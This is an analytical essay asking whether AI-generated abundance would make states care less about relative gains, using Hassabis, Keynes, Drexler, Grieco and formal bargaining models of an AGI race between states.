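# Would AI-generated abundance make states stop caring about relative position?

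## The claim that plenty would end rivalry, and the terms it needs

States compete for wealth, territory and influence, and one old explanation is that these things are scarce. Some AI researchers and executives expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities people have, to end much of that scarcity. They foresee abundance, a rise in total output by tens to thousands of times, large enough to meet every material need at low cost. On this view, a government in such a world would care about its own country's gains and not much mind whether a rival gained more.

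Whether plenty would end rivalry matters well before any abundance arrives. If every large state will end up rich whoever builds AGI first, then coming second is tolerable, and rivals have good reason to slow down together. But a promise of riches for all is unlikely to persuade anyone to stop racing if the runner-up will be at the winner's mercy.

### Hassabis on radical abundance

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told WIRED in 2025 that, if everything goes well, AGI should bring "an era of radical abundance, a kind of golden era" (quoted in Burleigh 2025, *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*). He had linked abundance to rivalry that April in an interview with TIME. He argued that people end up in a zero-sum game, where one side can gain only what another loses, because many things are finite today. He imagined a world that is "not a zero-sum game anymore,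 at least from a resource perspective" (Perrigo 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*).

Hassabis argues that if AI helps people master fusion, better batteries and superconductors, energy would cost next to nothing. That would make it cheap to desalinate seawater. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* from July 2025, he says that only fairly wealthy countries, such as Singapore and Israel, do this now. Rocket fuel would also become cheap, because electricity can split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen, and cheap rockets would open the asteroids to mining, though he allows that the infrastructure for mining them would take decades. At each step, countries would learn to produce something they might otherwise have fought over.

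The claim is easier to make for water than for land, since two states that share a river have less to quarrel about once both can desalinate seawater. Perrigo pointed out to Hassabis that land is finite. Hassabis later included land among the scarcities that AI would ease. Cheap energy and materials might let people live well on less land, but they would not create a second copy of a particular strait or holy city.

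Hassabis told TIME that scarcity is a major source of conflict but not the only one. He asked himself whether people would still want power, answered "Probably", and left the matter to politics. He told Fridman that other "human foibles" would remain. In his companion profile, *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (2025), Perrigo summarises Hassabis's vision as conflicts over scarce resources dissipating and peace following, then objects that abundance would leave companies and states with the same incentives to amass resources and compete. Both men expect the contest for power to outlast the contest for resources, but they disagree about how much of international rivalry comes from the contest for resources.

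### Keynes's two kinds of need

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that the standard of life in the advanced economies would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, and that the struggle for subsistence might then be over or nearly so. To answer the objection that human needs have no limit, he divided them into absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of their fellows, and relative needs, which people feel only because satisfying them brings a sense of superiority over others. He thought absolute needs could be satisfied, perhaps quite soon, and that people would then turn their energies to non-economic purposes. Relative needs might never be satisfied, because "the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

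Keynes was writing about people, but the division applies fairly well to states. Supplying a population with food, energy and medicine is a satiable goal, which a finite amount of resources can fully meet. First place among the powers is a positional good, because its value depends on others not having it.

The division between absolute and relative needs does not fit military defence, which matters a great deal to states. A country that wants an army able to hold off its neighbour's is trying to survive, and survival is an absolute need. But how strong its army must be depends on how strong the neighbour's is, and if the neighbour's output rises a hundredfold, the requirement may rise with it. A state with no desire to feel superior could therefore still have to compare itself with others.

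Keynes also made his forecast conditional on there being no important wars. In his essay, peace comes first and helps to produce plenty, whereas the hope about AI is that plenty will lead to peace.

### Absolute and relative gains

Scholars of international relations distinguish a state's absolute gain, which is what it gains compared with what it had before, from its relative gain, which is what it gains compared with what a rival gains. Relative position is where a state stands against others in power, wealth or rank.

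Suppose State A produces 100 units a year and State B produces 80, and we compare them only by output. The table shows three possible outcomes. A's relative gain is its own gain minus B's.

| Outcome | A's output | B's output | A's absolute gain | A's relative gain | A's output divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 80 | | | 1.25 |
| Both grow tenfold | 1,000 | 800 | +900 | +180 | 1.25 |
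| B overtakes | 1,000 | 1,200 | +900 | −220 | 0.83 |
| Near-stagnation | 110 | 80 | +10 | +10 | 1.38 |

Suppose A must choose between having 900 while B overtakes it and nearly stagnating. A government that cares only about absolute gains takes the 900. One that cares only about relative gains prefers to stagnate, with about a ninth of the wealth it could have had. Probably no real government cares about only one kind of gain. The claim is that abundance would make governments much more willing to take the 900.

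In the row where both economies grow tenfold, A's lead rises from 20 units to 200, but the ratio between the two economies' outputs stays at 1.25, as it would if both grew a thousandfold. Abundance spread evenly therefore doesn't change relative position, so it can reduce rivalry only by making relative position matter less.

Could it? That depends on why A minds being behind. One possibility is that A minds for its own sake: its leaders or citizens want to be first, and second place is a loss however well they eat. Another is that A minds because output can buy weapons, and a richer B might one day use them. Realists, the school of international relations theory that puts security at the centre, have mostly had this second motive in view. (A might also want weight in deciding who holds which territory and who writes the rules, which again makes position a means to something else.)

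To separate the motives, suppose A has a perfect guarantee that B can never attack or coerce it. If A cared only about safety, it should now be content with 1,000 against B's 1,200. If A still objects, it wants rank or influence over others, which a guarantee of safety can't provide. The difference matters for policy because diplomats and engineers can at least try to build safety in other ways, such as inspections or better defences, but nobody knows how to increase the number of states that can rank first.

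Hassabis himself offers a small example of concern for position as a means to an end. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he secured a promise that Google would not put DeepMind's technology to military use. That promise has lapsed. When Perrigo asked whether this was a compromise, Hassabis said it was not, arguing that the world has become more dangerous and the victory of democratic values is no longer certain. He was talking about the transition to abundance, during which he thinks it matters who is ahead.

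### What "stop caring" could mean

The phrase hides at least three different predictions, and it is possible to accept one and reject the others.

The boldest version of the claim is that states would come to want different things. State A would see B at 1,200, know that it had fallen behind, and not mind. Cheap energy alone seems unlikely to change what states want in this way, and Hassabis does not predict that it will, since he expects people to keep wanting power.

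A more modest prediction is that states would want the same things as before, but rivalry would no longer benefit them. A still dislikes being second, but it now has 1,000 units to lose in a war, and B's mines would bring it only materials that it can already make for almost nothing. Of the three predictions, this is the closest to what Hassabis says, and Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technologies, has worked out a version for states. But abundance would reduce the value of only some prizes. A position from which B could never threaten A again may be worth as much to A as before, or more.

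States might also remain rivals, with something real to gain from rivalry, yet become able to reach agreements that they could not reach before. In the case where B overtakes A, suppose that A can block the whole development, perhaps by withholding computer chips. B could offer to share the gains. A transfer of about 222 units a year would restore A's old lead of 1.25 to 1 and leave B with about 978, twelve times what it has today. Both would do far better than under stagnation, without A having to stop caring about relative position. In the poorer world there was no such surplus to divide. But B would have to keep paying once it had the larger economy and no longer needed A's consent. Scholars call it a commitment problem when a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it, and a larger surplus does not obviously solve that problem.

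Evidence for one of these predictions can be irrelevant to another. A treaty between two rich rivals is evidence about which agreements states can reach, but it may not be evidence about what they want. Even if a public's wants change and it grows indifferent to national rank, its government may keep arming because the neighbour does.

"What a state wants" is shorthand for the aims of its leaders, voters, army, foreign ministry and firms, which may differ. Plenty might satisfy a public that mainly wanted comfort and security. It is less clear what it would offer a general staff whose job is to compare its forces with a rival's, or a ruler who wants to be remembered for overtaking that rival. The effect of abundance on a state's conduct therefore depends on whose aims prevail.

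AI could change that too. Perrigo asks what leverage citizens will keep once governments and companies no longer rely on them to generate wealth. In the interview, he suggested to Hassabis that people won democracy largely because they could withhold their labour and threaten revolt. Hassabis answered "Maybe". If Perrigo is right, the people most easily satisfied by plenty could also have the least say over whether their state competes.

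### How large the abundance is, and how far off

Hassabis told The Guardian that AI will bring change "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster" (Crouse, 2025), but he gives no figure for output and doesn't say what the comparison measures. He is more definite about timing. In February 2026 he described a turbulent transition of about a decade on the way to radical abundance, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune. In May he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and thought 2029 possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*.

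The American economy is growing well by ordinary standards. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that output rose at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second. The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and business investment, including the AI build-out. Spending on data centres counts towards output even if the machines in them make no one richer, so this growth is at best indirect evidence that abundance is coming.

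Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better place to look for that, and recent figures show no take-off. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, as Newsroom America reported in *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That figure came out three weeks before the upward revision to output, so it may be revised up too. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and the gain over the year to the third quarter was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The agency's preliminary estimate for the year to the end of 2025, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), was 2.8%.

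An economy growing at 4.3% a year would take about 55 years to grow tenfold, the minimum that counts as abundance here, and about 164 years to grow a thousandfold. To grow tenfold in a decade, it would have to expand by 26% a year, and to grow a thousandfold in that time, it would have to double every year.

Current short-term forecasts do not show such growth. Menzie Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, reports a running estimate of 2.9% growth for the fourth quarter of 2026, a slowdown. At that rate, tenfold growth would take about 80 years. Such an estimate covers only one quarter and extrapolates from recent data, so it could not show a break in the trend that begins with AGI. Hassabis told Axios that his economist friends are "still not taking this seriously enough". He may be right, but the governments now deciding whether to race or cooperate are doing so in an economy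 that grows by a few percent a year.

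## Why a far larger total could weaken the fight over shares

In an economy that grows by a few percent a year, a state that wants to become much richer soon has to take something from somebody else. Drexler thinks the prospect of a vastly larger total would weaken the motive to do so. He presented this case at an effective altruism conference in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), and in August 2024 he published an essay with the same title in his online series, *AI Prospects*. The name comes from the economic term "Pareto-preferred", which describes an outcome that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In a "Paretotopian" future, almost everyone gains a great deal.

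The argument does not require states to become generous or to change what they want. International relations scholars have begun to notice it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Drexler's essay for the idea that scarcity could largely disappear as a source of conflict. They also warn that states might go to war because they fear a rival is about to overtake them.

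### The argument in four steps

1. Resources have diminishing returns: each further unit adds less value than the one before.
2. AI could expand the total about a thousandfold, and governments can see this coming before they decide how to act.
3. A state that tries to seize a larger share risks conflict, and with it the gains it would otherwise have had.
4. So a secure and reasonably fair share is worth more than an attempt to grab most of the total.

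Drexler represents diminishing returns with a logarithm, so every doubling has the same value. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. One can compare two outcomes by counting the doublings between them.

The thousandfold figure is also an illustration. Drexler expects very large growth because AI can automate research and development, including research on AI itself, and then production. He told the conference that energy on the scale of the solar system was technically realistic but that policymakers would not find it credible. He suggested arguing from more modest prospects, such as very cheap solar power.

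With growth on this scale, a state can get a much smaller share than its rival and still end up far richer than before. Suppose the total is 1 today and States A and B each have half. If the total grows by 50% and A takes 90% of it, B ends up with 0.15, less than a third of what it had. If the total instead grows a thousandfold and A still takes 90%, B ends up with 100, or two hundred times what it had.

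Drexler's argument in the talk against trying to take the 90% was that "greed brings risk". Other parties will oppose a grab but may accept a division that looks fair to them. The essay adds that the losses from conflict could include global destruction, which would easily outweigh the extra gain.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion without relying on diminishing returns. They argue that a smaller share of an enormous total could be more, in absolute terms, than a state should expect from trying to win the contest. Suppose cooperation guarantees A 30% of a total of 1,000, while competition gives it an even chance of nothing or 90% of a total that sabotage has cut to 500. A would get 300 units from cooperation and an average of 225 from competition. This version of the argument depends on how much damage competition would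 do. They also warn that the new wealth might end up in only a few hands.

### How much risk a grab is worth

Drexler argues from diagrams and doesn't say how large a risk of failure should deter a state from trying to seize a larger share. As an illustration, suppose states A and B each start with half of the current total. They can split the new, larger total evenly, or A can try to seize 90% of it. If the attempt fails, A is left with only what it had at the start.

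Call the growth factor G and the chance of failure p. An even split gives A a gain of log G. A successful grab gives log(1.8G), since 90% is 1.8 times 50%, and a failed one gives nothing. The grab is worth trying as long as (1 − p) × log(1.8G) is greater than log G, which means p must be less than log 1.8 ÷ log(1.8G).

| Growth in the total | A's gain from an even split, in doublings | Extra gain from a successful grab, in doublings | Highest risk of failure worth running |
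|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.58 | 0.85 | 59% |
| 10 times | 3.32 | 0.85 | 20% |
| 100 times | 6.64 | 0.85 | 11% |
| 1,000 times | 9.97 | 0.85 | 8% |

With growth of 1.5 times, a successful grab more than doubles A's gain, so A should try it even if it will probably fail. With growth of 1,000 times, A would risk ten doublings to gain less than one more. The highest chance of failure A should accept falls by 39 percentage points between growth of 1.5 times and tenfold growth, but by only three between a hundredfold and a thousandfold. Most of the change therefore comes early, and the argument, if it works at all, does not require astronomical wealth.

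The argument that a far larger total could weaken the fight over shares depends on diminishing returns. A state that valued every unit equally would accept up to a 71% risk of failure at the lowest growth rate and up to 44% at the highest, and further growth would not lower that limit.

The result also depends on how much A would lose if a grab failed. Suppose a failed grab destroyed nine tenths of what A has today, as a large war might. The limits would then be 18% with growth of 1.5 times and 6% with growth of 1,000 times. Abundance makes less difference in this case because the fear of ruin already deters A in the poorer world. States with nuclear-armed rivals are roughly in that position now.

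### The prize does not shrink

The 0.85s in the table show the main weakness. Under logarithmic value, moving from 50% to 90% of the total is worth the same at every scale, and it shrinks only relative to the gain from growth. So A has a reason for restraint while a fight could forfeit that growth, but the reason disappears once the growth is secured.

Suppose the thousandfold expansion has happened, A and B hold 500 units each, and A is considering a bid for 900. If the bid fails, A is unlikely to fall back to the 0.5 units it had before AI, but it might end up with 100 to B's 900. In that case, the bid is worth making at up to a 27% risk of failure. When only shares are at stake, abundance doesn't change that threshold, which would be 27% whether the total were 1 or a million.

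Drexler concedes the point in a note to the essay. A logarithm gives equal value to doubling $100,000 a year and doubling $100 million a year, yet he thinks most people would be far more motivated by the first. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the situation of the person judging it, and that his argument requires decision-makers to face, in effect, a single decision about the whole expansion. He repeats this condition in a note to his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, saying that the move must be a single large one, not a series of small steps.

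The example of the two salaries can be read in two ways. People may value the second $100 million less than the second $100,000 even after they become rich. In that case, returns diminish faster than a logarithm implies, and a rich state will remain relaxed about its share. Alternatively, the second $100 million may seem unimportant only to people who are far from earning that much, and people who already have $100 million a year may want to double it as keenly as anyone. Drexler's remark about standpoint suggests the second reading, in which case states' restraint may not last once they become rich.

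The argument is weaker if governments decide in steps, even before everyone is rich. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings. If governments look only one doubling ahead, then A, starting from an equal share, puts only one doubling at risk instead of ten, and should accept up to a 46% risk of failure.

States may have to decide how to divide the wealth more than once, because the growth could take decades. Growiec and Prettner (2025) suggest in *The Economics of p(doom)* that output in a fully automated economy might grow by 20% to 30% a year. Even at those rates, which would be extraordinary by any past standard, a thousandfold expansion would take between 26 and 38 years. Few governments stay in office that long, and each new one would judge the division of wealth from its country's position at the time. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson complained that Drexler's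 earlier book *Radical Abundance* gave no reason to expect abundance to arrive suddenly. Hanson was writing about atomically precise manufacturing, which he guessed was one to three centuries away. Automated research is a better reason to expect speed, but governments would still need to believe in rapid growth before it happened.

An agreement signed before the expansion could replace many decisions with one. But it would have to bind governments after they had become rich, which brings back the commitment problem.

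The table takes the risk of failure as given, but that risk depends on whether B fights back, and abundance changes B's calculation too. With growth of 1.5 times, a grab would leave B poorer than it is today, so B has strong reason to resist. With growth of 1,000 times, B gains 7.6 doublings by giving in, against ten from an even split. If B would lose all of the growth by resisting and failing, it should resist only when its chance of success is better than 77%. Abundance therefore makes B more willing to accept a grab, even as it makes A less keen to attempt one, and if A knows this, the grab looks safer. Drexler's claim that greed brings risk must then rest on something other than B's material interest, such as its pride or its fear of what A would do with 900 units to B's 100.

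### How satiable goals would repair the argument

A logarithm rises slowly, but it never stops rising. The argument would be much stronger if value had a ceiling.

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of human extinction a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for faster growth. They use a standard family of value functions in which a number, θ (theta), sets how fast returns diminish. The logarithm is the case where θ is 1. If θ is 1 or less, value can grow without limit as wealth grows, but if θ is above 1, even vast wealth adds only a finite amount of value, and the planner becomes far more cautious. Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1, which agrees with most estimates of individuals' aversion to risk.

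If θ = 2, the highest figure they consider, a state whose resources grow to x times today's level gains 1 − 1/x in value. Doubling its resources gives it half of all the value there is to gain, tenfold growth gives it 90%, and thousandfold growth gives it 99.9%. In the two-state illustration, the highest risk worth running drops from 47% when resources grow to 1.5 times today's level to 0.04%, or about one in 2,250, when they grow to 1,000 times.

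More importantly, the prize now shrinks. Moving from 50% to 90% is worth a thousand times less in the rich world than it is today, so a state that is already rich and deciding step by step would find it trivial beside any cost that does not shrink with wealth, such as the lives of its soldiers or a small chance of annihilation. (If a grab put nothing but wealth at stake, scale would still cancel out, but neither side would have much to win or lose.)

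The fight over shares would weaken further if states had goals that could be fully met. If each state needs fifty times its present resources to get everything it wants, then a tenth of a thousandfold total is four times what either state needs. A has no reason to grab the rest, and B can lose most of its share and still get everything it wants.

States' goals may not have this shape, since the estimates behind θ concern individuals and their consumption. Growiec and Prettner note that the choice to deploy transformative AI may fall to a few political leaders or company heads with an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, and they treat the cases with no ceiling as partly capturing that possibility. Hanson has a more basic objection. He writes that most economists long ago gave up on the idea that people will be satisfied once they have "enough", and he expects nations with less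 energy or poorer designs to feel poor by comparison and struggle to catch up.

Hanson's objection is stronger against the idea that consumption can be satiated than against Drexler's claim about war. People may envy a richer country even if it has no mine or trade route worth invading for.

### The cornucopia

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives an example, under the heading "Cornucopia", of how much growth it would take to satisfy the more modest goals outright. Every person alive would get a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year, plus excellent healthcare and entertainment, for 5% of world output. For 7.6 billion people, the income alone comes to about $304 trillion a year, so world output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. That is roughly 50 times its 2017 level adjusted for purchasing power, or 75 times at market exchange rates.

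Either way it takes about six doublings. Over the past century, world output per person has doubled about every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. Bostrom and colleagues cite Hanson's argument that, after human-level machine intelligence, the economy could double every year or even every month. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years, which is short enough for something like the single decision Drexler describes. If output grew a thousandfold, as in Drexler's example, the same income guarantee would cost less than 0.4% of world output.

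Bostrom and colleagues focus mainly on how this affects generosity. Whether a poor state spends 0.1% of its output on foreign aid or nothing makes little difference to the world. But if a state were so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone on Earth an excellent quality of life, the difference between giving 0.1% and giving nothing would be enormous, while the difference between 0.1% and 10% might hardly matter. They conclude that the priority in such a world is to ensure that generosity doesn't fall to zero. They call this minimal goodwill "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

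Losing might seem less terrible to a government in a race, because a winner with even slight goodwill could leave its people far richer than they are now. But a winner with no goodwill could leave it with nothing. An agreement made before anyone knows who will win might secure the 0.1%.

Bostrom and colleagues also limit their claim to values that nobody directly opposes and that compete with other values only for resources. B's hospitals fit this description, since paying for them costs A some money but defeats none of A's aims. B's wish to be able to stand up to A doesn't fit if A wants to dominate B, because A will oppose that wish however cheaply B could satisfy it.

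### Which goals a state can satisfy

Health and income are the best candidates for goals that can be fully met, and Keynes's absolute needs would probably cost less than $40,000 a year for each person. But what counts as enough may rise. Bostrom and colleagues expect superintelligence to make possible treatments that stop ageing from limiting lifespan, and once these exist, a health service that looked complete the year before will look inadequate. Many people in the richest countries already have $40,000 a year and would like more.

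No fixed amount of resources is enough to achieve other goals, such as military superiority, first rank or control of a particular piece of territory. The same is true of ambitions with no stopping point, such as spreading an ideology or settling as much of space as possible. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> stars are within humanity's reach. A government that wanted as many stars as it could get might value each one about equally, and would then accept a 44% risk of failure.

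It is less clear whether power over others has diminishing returns. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that for typical individuals the returns diminish rapidly, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. That seems right about most people, but those who rise to lead great powers are less likely to be typical in this respect.

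States have both absolute and relative goals, and the balance between them may shift as they grow richer. If a state can meet its people's material needs with less than 1% of its output, it may spend the rest on science, art or leisure. But it could also spend far more than today on competing for rank or military advantage without leaving anyone short. Abundance reduces both what a state could gain by seizing resources and what its people must give up for rivalry.

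### Drexler's reservations

Drexler says that a vast increase in resources can soften the problem of status "to some degree", because very unequal wealth becomes compatible with a high standard of living for everybody. In the 2018 talk, the billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the global poor stay at the bottom but have orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy those at the top, who keep their rank, and those at the bottom who mainly want to stop being poor, but not a state that is second and wants to be first.

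He is less hopeful about power over others, which the essay says "remains problematic" and is part of the wider question of security among unequal actors. He told the conference that people object to others having great wealth because the wealthy tend to use it at other people's expense. He answers that defensive systems could protect the weaker party whatever the stronger one owned.

In another essay, *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler assigns rough scores to two states choosing between cooperation and domination. If both cooperate, each gets 95 points. If one seeks domination while the other cooperates, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. If both seek domination, each faces an uncertain result between those extremes. The difference between 95 and 100 is small because there is so much material wealth available that winning everything adds little. Drexler admits in a note that five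 points may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of reclaiming sacred national soil.

Even if five points is right, the payoffs alone don't make cooperation the better choice. If B cooperates, A does slightly better by seeking domination, with 100 instead of 95. If B seeks domination, A does much better by doing the same, since the alternative is a certain −100. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to do what leaves both worse off. Abundance has cut the gain from seeking domination to five points, but a state that cooperates while its rival seeks domination still ends up 195 points worse off than if both had cooperated. Drexler writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." He thinks states would cooperate if each could be confident of the other, and he looks to verification and defensive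 weapons, rather than wealth, to supply that confidence.

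## How much concern for a rival's gains defeats the argument

In the calculations so far, State A has valued only its own resources. Realists doubt that governments are so indifferent to their rivals. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, proposed a formula in which a rival's payoff counts too:

utility = own payoff − k × (rival's payoff − own payoff)

The number k is the state's sensitivity to relative gains, or how heavily it counts a rival's gain as its own loss. When k is zero, only absolute gains matter to the state. When k is above zero, a gap in the rival's favour lowers the state's utility and a gap in the state's favour raises it.

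Grieco was arguing against scholars who thought international institutions could get states to cooperate by making cheating harder. He replied that a state might refuse even a deal everyone would honour, because its partner could gain more from the deal and later turn the difference into military or bargaining power.

Bigger payoffs do little to overcome this, because they increase the gap between A's and B's gains in the same proportion as A's own gain. In the earlier example, A can gain 900 units while B gains 1,120 and overtakes it, or A can gain 10 while B gains nothing. By Grieco's formula, the first outcome is worth 900 − 220k to A and the second is worth 10 + 10k, so A prefers the first as long as k is below about 3.9. If both gains in the first outcome were a hundred times larger, that limit would rise only to about 4.1.

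The formula allows some deals that Grieco's prose seems to rule out. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, describes a state that would gain 25 units from a deal while its partner gained 60. With k at 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state accepts it although its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout thinks this fits poorly with Grieco's claim that states turn down such deals. The case is interesting for the question of abundance because such a state can care about its rival's gains and still be open to persuasion.

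Grieco thought k varies between pairs of states. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on his work, explains that k is lower between long-standing allies who face a common enemy. It is higher for a state in relative decline, or when a partner can easily convert its gains into military strength. Grieco thought k never falls to zero, even between allies.

His evidence came from the trade codes that the United States, the European Community and others agreed in the 1970s. By his account, the Community gained a great deal from the codes on government procurement and technical standards, yet it resisted taking them further because the Americans stood to gain more. These were rich allies, so the case suggests that prosperity and friendship don't remove concern about relative gains. But governments also resist trade agreements to protect their own firms, and outsiders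 can't easily tell the two motives apart.

### A deal while the winner is unknown

Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens if a state rejects a deal. A government may hate that an ally will gain more from a pact and still sign it if the alternative is defeat by a common enemy. In a race to build AGI, the alternative to a deal could be just as bad.

The research group Forethought models this choice in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). In the model, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other actors. The winner will then hold 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both governments value resources by their logarithm, and they agree on each side's odds of winning.

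At even odds, each side gets either 10,000 units, which has a base-10 logarithm of 4, or 1 unit, which has a logarithm of 0. The average is 2, the logarithm of 100, so each government would give up the race for a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement could offer each of them 5,000. After both receive the 100 they require, 9,800 units remain to be divided.

| American chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus, as a share of the total |
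|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

The surplus shrinks as it becomes clearer which state will win, because the smallest share the favourite would accept rises towards the whole total, while the underdog's is already close to zero. At 99-1 odds in favour of the United States, China would accept almost nothing, but that is fewer than 100 units less than it would accept at even odds, and the United States would require another 9,000.

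Waiting therefore reduces the expected surplus, even if one side hopes its luck will turn. Suppose the American chance is 90% and next year's news is equally likely to move it to 99% or 81%. The average chance is still 90%, but the surplus would be 9% of the total in one case and 83% in the other, an average of 46%, against 60% today. Forethought shows that this fall occurs from any starting point. The favourite may still want to hold out for better terms, but the underdog can concede enough to make settling now worthwhile for both.

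In the model, greater abundance means a larger total, which does little to make up for lopsided odds. If the total were a million units instead of 10,000, the surplus at 99-1 odds would rise only from 9% to 13% of the total. At even odds, it would rise from 98% to 99.8%.

### Adding the rival's share

Forethought's two governments do not mind how much the other one gets. To see what happens if they do, suppose as an illustration that each judges an outcome like this:

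value = log<sub>10</sub>(own units) − k × log<sub>10</sub>(rival's units)

When k is zero, this is Forethought's model. For any k, an even split is worth 3.7 × (1 − k), since the base-10 logarithm of 5,000 is about 3.7. The race is worth either 4 or −4k, with equal probability, which averages 2 × (1 − k). The even split is therefore better by 1.7 × (1 − k).

That advantage halves when k is 0.5 and vanishes when k is 1. With a million units to share, the 1.7 becomes 2.7, and with a trillion it becomes 5.7, but at k = 1 the advantage is still zero because the state cares only about the ratio between its own resources and its rival's. An even split fixes that ratio at one to one. The race offers equal chances of 10,000 to 1 and 1 to 10,000, which cancel out for such a state.

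(This k is not on Grieco's scale. In his formula an extra unit for the state itself adds 1 + k to its utility, and an extra unit for the rival subtracts k, so the rival never counts for quite as much. His k of 1 gives the same balance as 0.5 here, and Lieshout's 0.7 the same as about 0.41. Only an infinite k in Grieco's formula would match k = 1 here.)

Below 1, concern for position narrows the range of possible deals without closing it.

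| k, for both sides | Least each side would accept at even odds | Range of splits acceptable to both | Highest odds at which the favourite accepts an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,800 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 951 | 8,097 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 3,990 | 2,020 | 52% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0 | 50% |

The last column may matter more than the others. When neither side minds the other's share (k = 0), they can divide the future equally even if one of them is nine times as likely to win. At k = 0.5, the favourite refuses an equal division once its chances pass 64%, although it may accept a lopsided one. Forethought assumes that the two sides agree on the odds, but a government could also refuse because it overestimates its chances. If both sides believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each would accept an equal division at k = 0 but refuse it at k = 0.5.

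Two states that care only about relative position (k = 1) have nothing to bargain over, since whatever improves the ratio for one worsens it equally for the other. If only one of them has k at 1, they can reach a deal. At even odds, that state would accept any share of the gains above half, and a partner that cared only about absolute gains would let it have up to 99%. The state that cares more about relative position may then get the better deal, which gives every government a reason to claim that it cares about relative position.

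### Equal growth against a grab

The same term changes the earlier comparison between sharing the growth and seizing 90% of the enlarged total. States A and B again start with half the total each. If both grow a thousandfold, A's value rises by 3 × (1 − k). If A instead takes 90% of the enlarged total, it gains a further 0.26 from its own larger share and 0.70k from B's smaller one. At k = 0.5, B's smaller share accounts for more than half of this further gain.

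Thousandfold growth outweighs this extra gain only if k is below about 0.74. The limit is 0.44 for tenfold growth and 0.86 for millionfold growth, so going from thousandfold to millionfold growth raises it by only 0.12.

At those limits, A would attempt the grab even with a 50% chance of failure. The table below gives the highest risk of failure that A should accept at other values of k, if both states lose all their growth when a grab fails.

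| k | Tenfold growth | Thousandfold growth | Millionfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 29% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Abundance makes a state more cautious if it cares partly about position, but has no effect on one that cares only about position. The top row shows Drexler's case. In the bottom row, A would attempt the grab no matter how likely it was to fail, because failure would return it to parity with B, which is also what sharing would give it.

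A purely positional state (k = 1) can still be deterred, but only by the prospect of falling behind. If a failed bid would leave B with the 90%, A should try only when its chance of success is above 50%. That limit is the same at every level of wealth, as was the 27% limit for a state that ignored its rival's share.

These figures depend on using a logarithm for the rival's resources as well as the state's own. The logarithm implies that a rival's rise from 1 unit to 10 hurts the state as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000, which probably overstates how much a dominant power would mind the progress of a very weak one. The conclusion about k = 1 is more robust, because any state that cares only about the ratio will be indifferent to growth that doesn't change it.

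### Whether k falls with wealth

All of this treats k as a fixed trait. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's essay, follows Robert Powell in arguing that this confuses an effect with a cause, because how much a state minds relative gains depends on how dangerous its surroundings are. Grieco partly agreed with Powell, calling his model constructive in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange between the two of them and Snidal, but he thought it left out other reasons states care about relative gains.

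If k has causes, abundance could lower it by changing them. But abundance seems more likely to change several of the causes in this literature in ways that raise k. Grieco's k rises when a partner can turn its gains into military strength, and an economy whose factories and research run on AI could probably do that faster than today's economies can. It also rises for a state in relative decline, and rapid growth could put a great power in that position within a few years.

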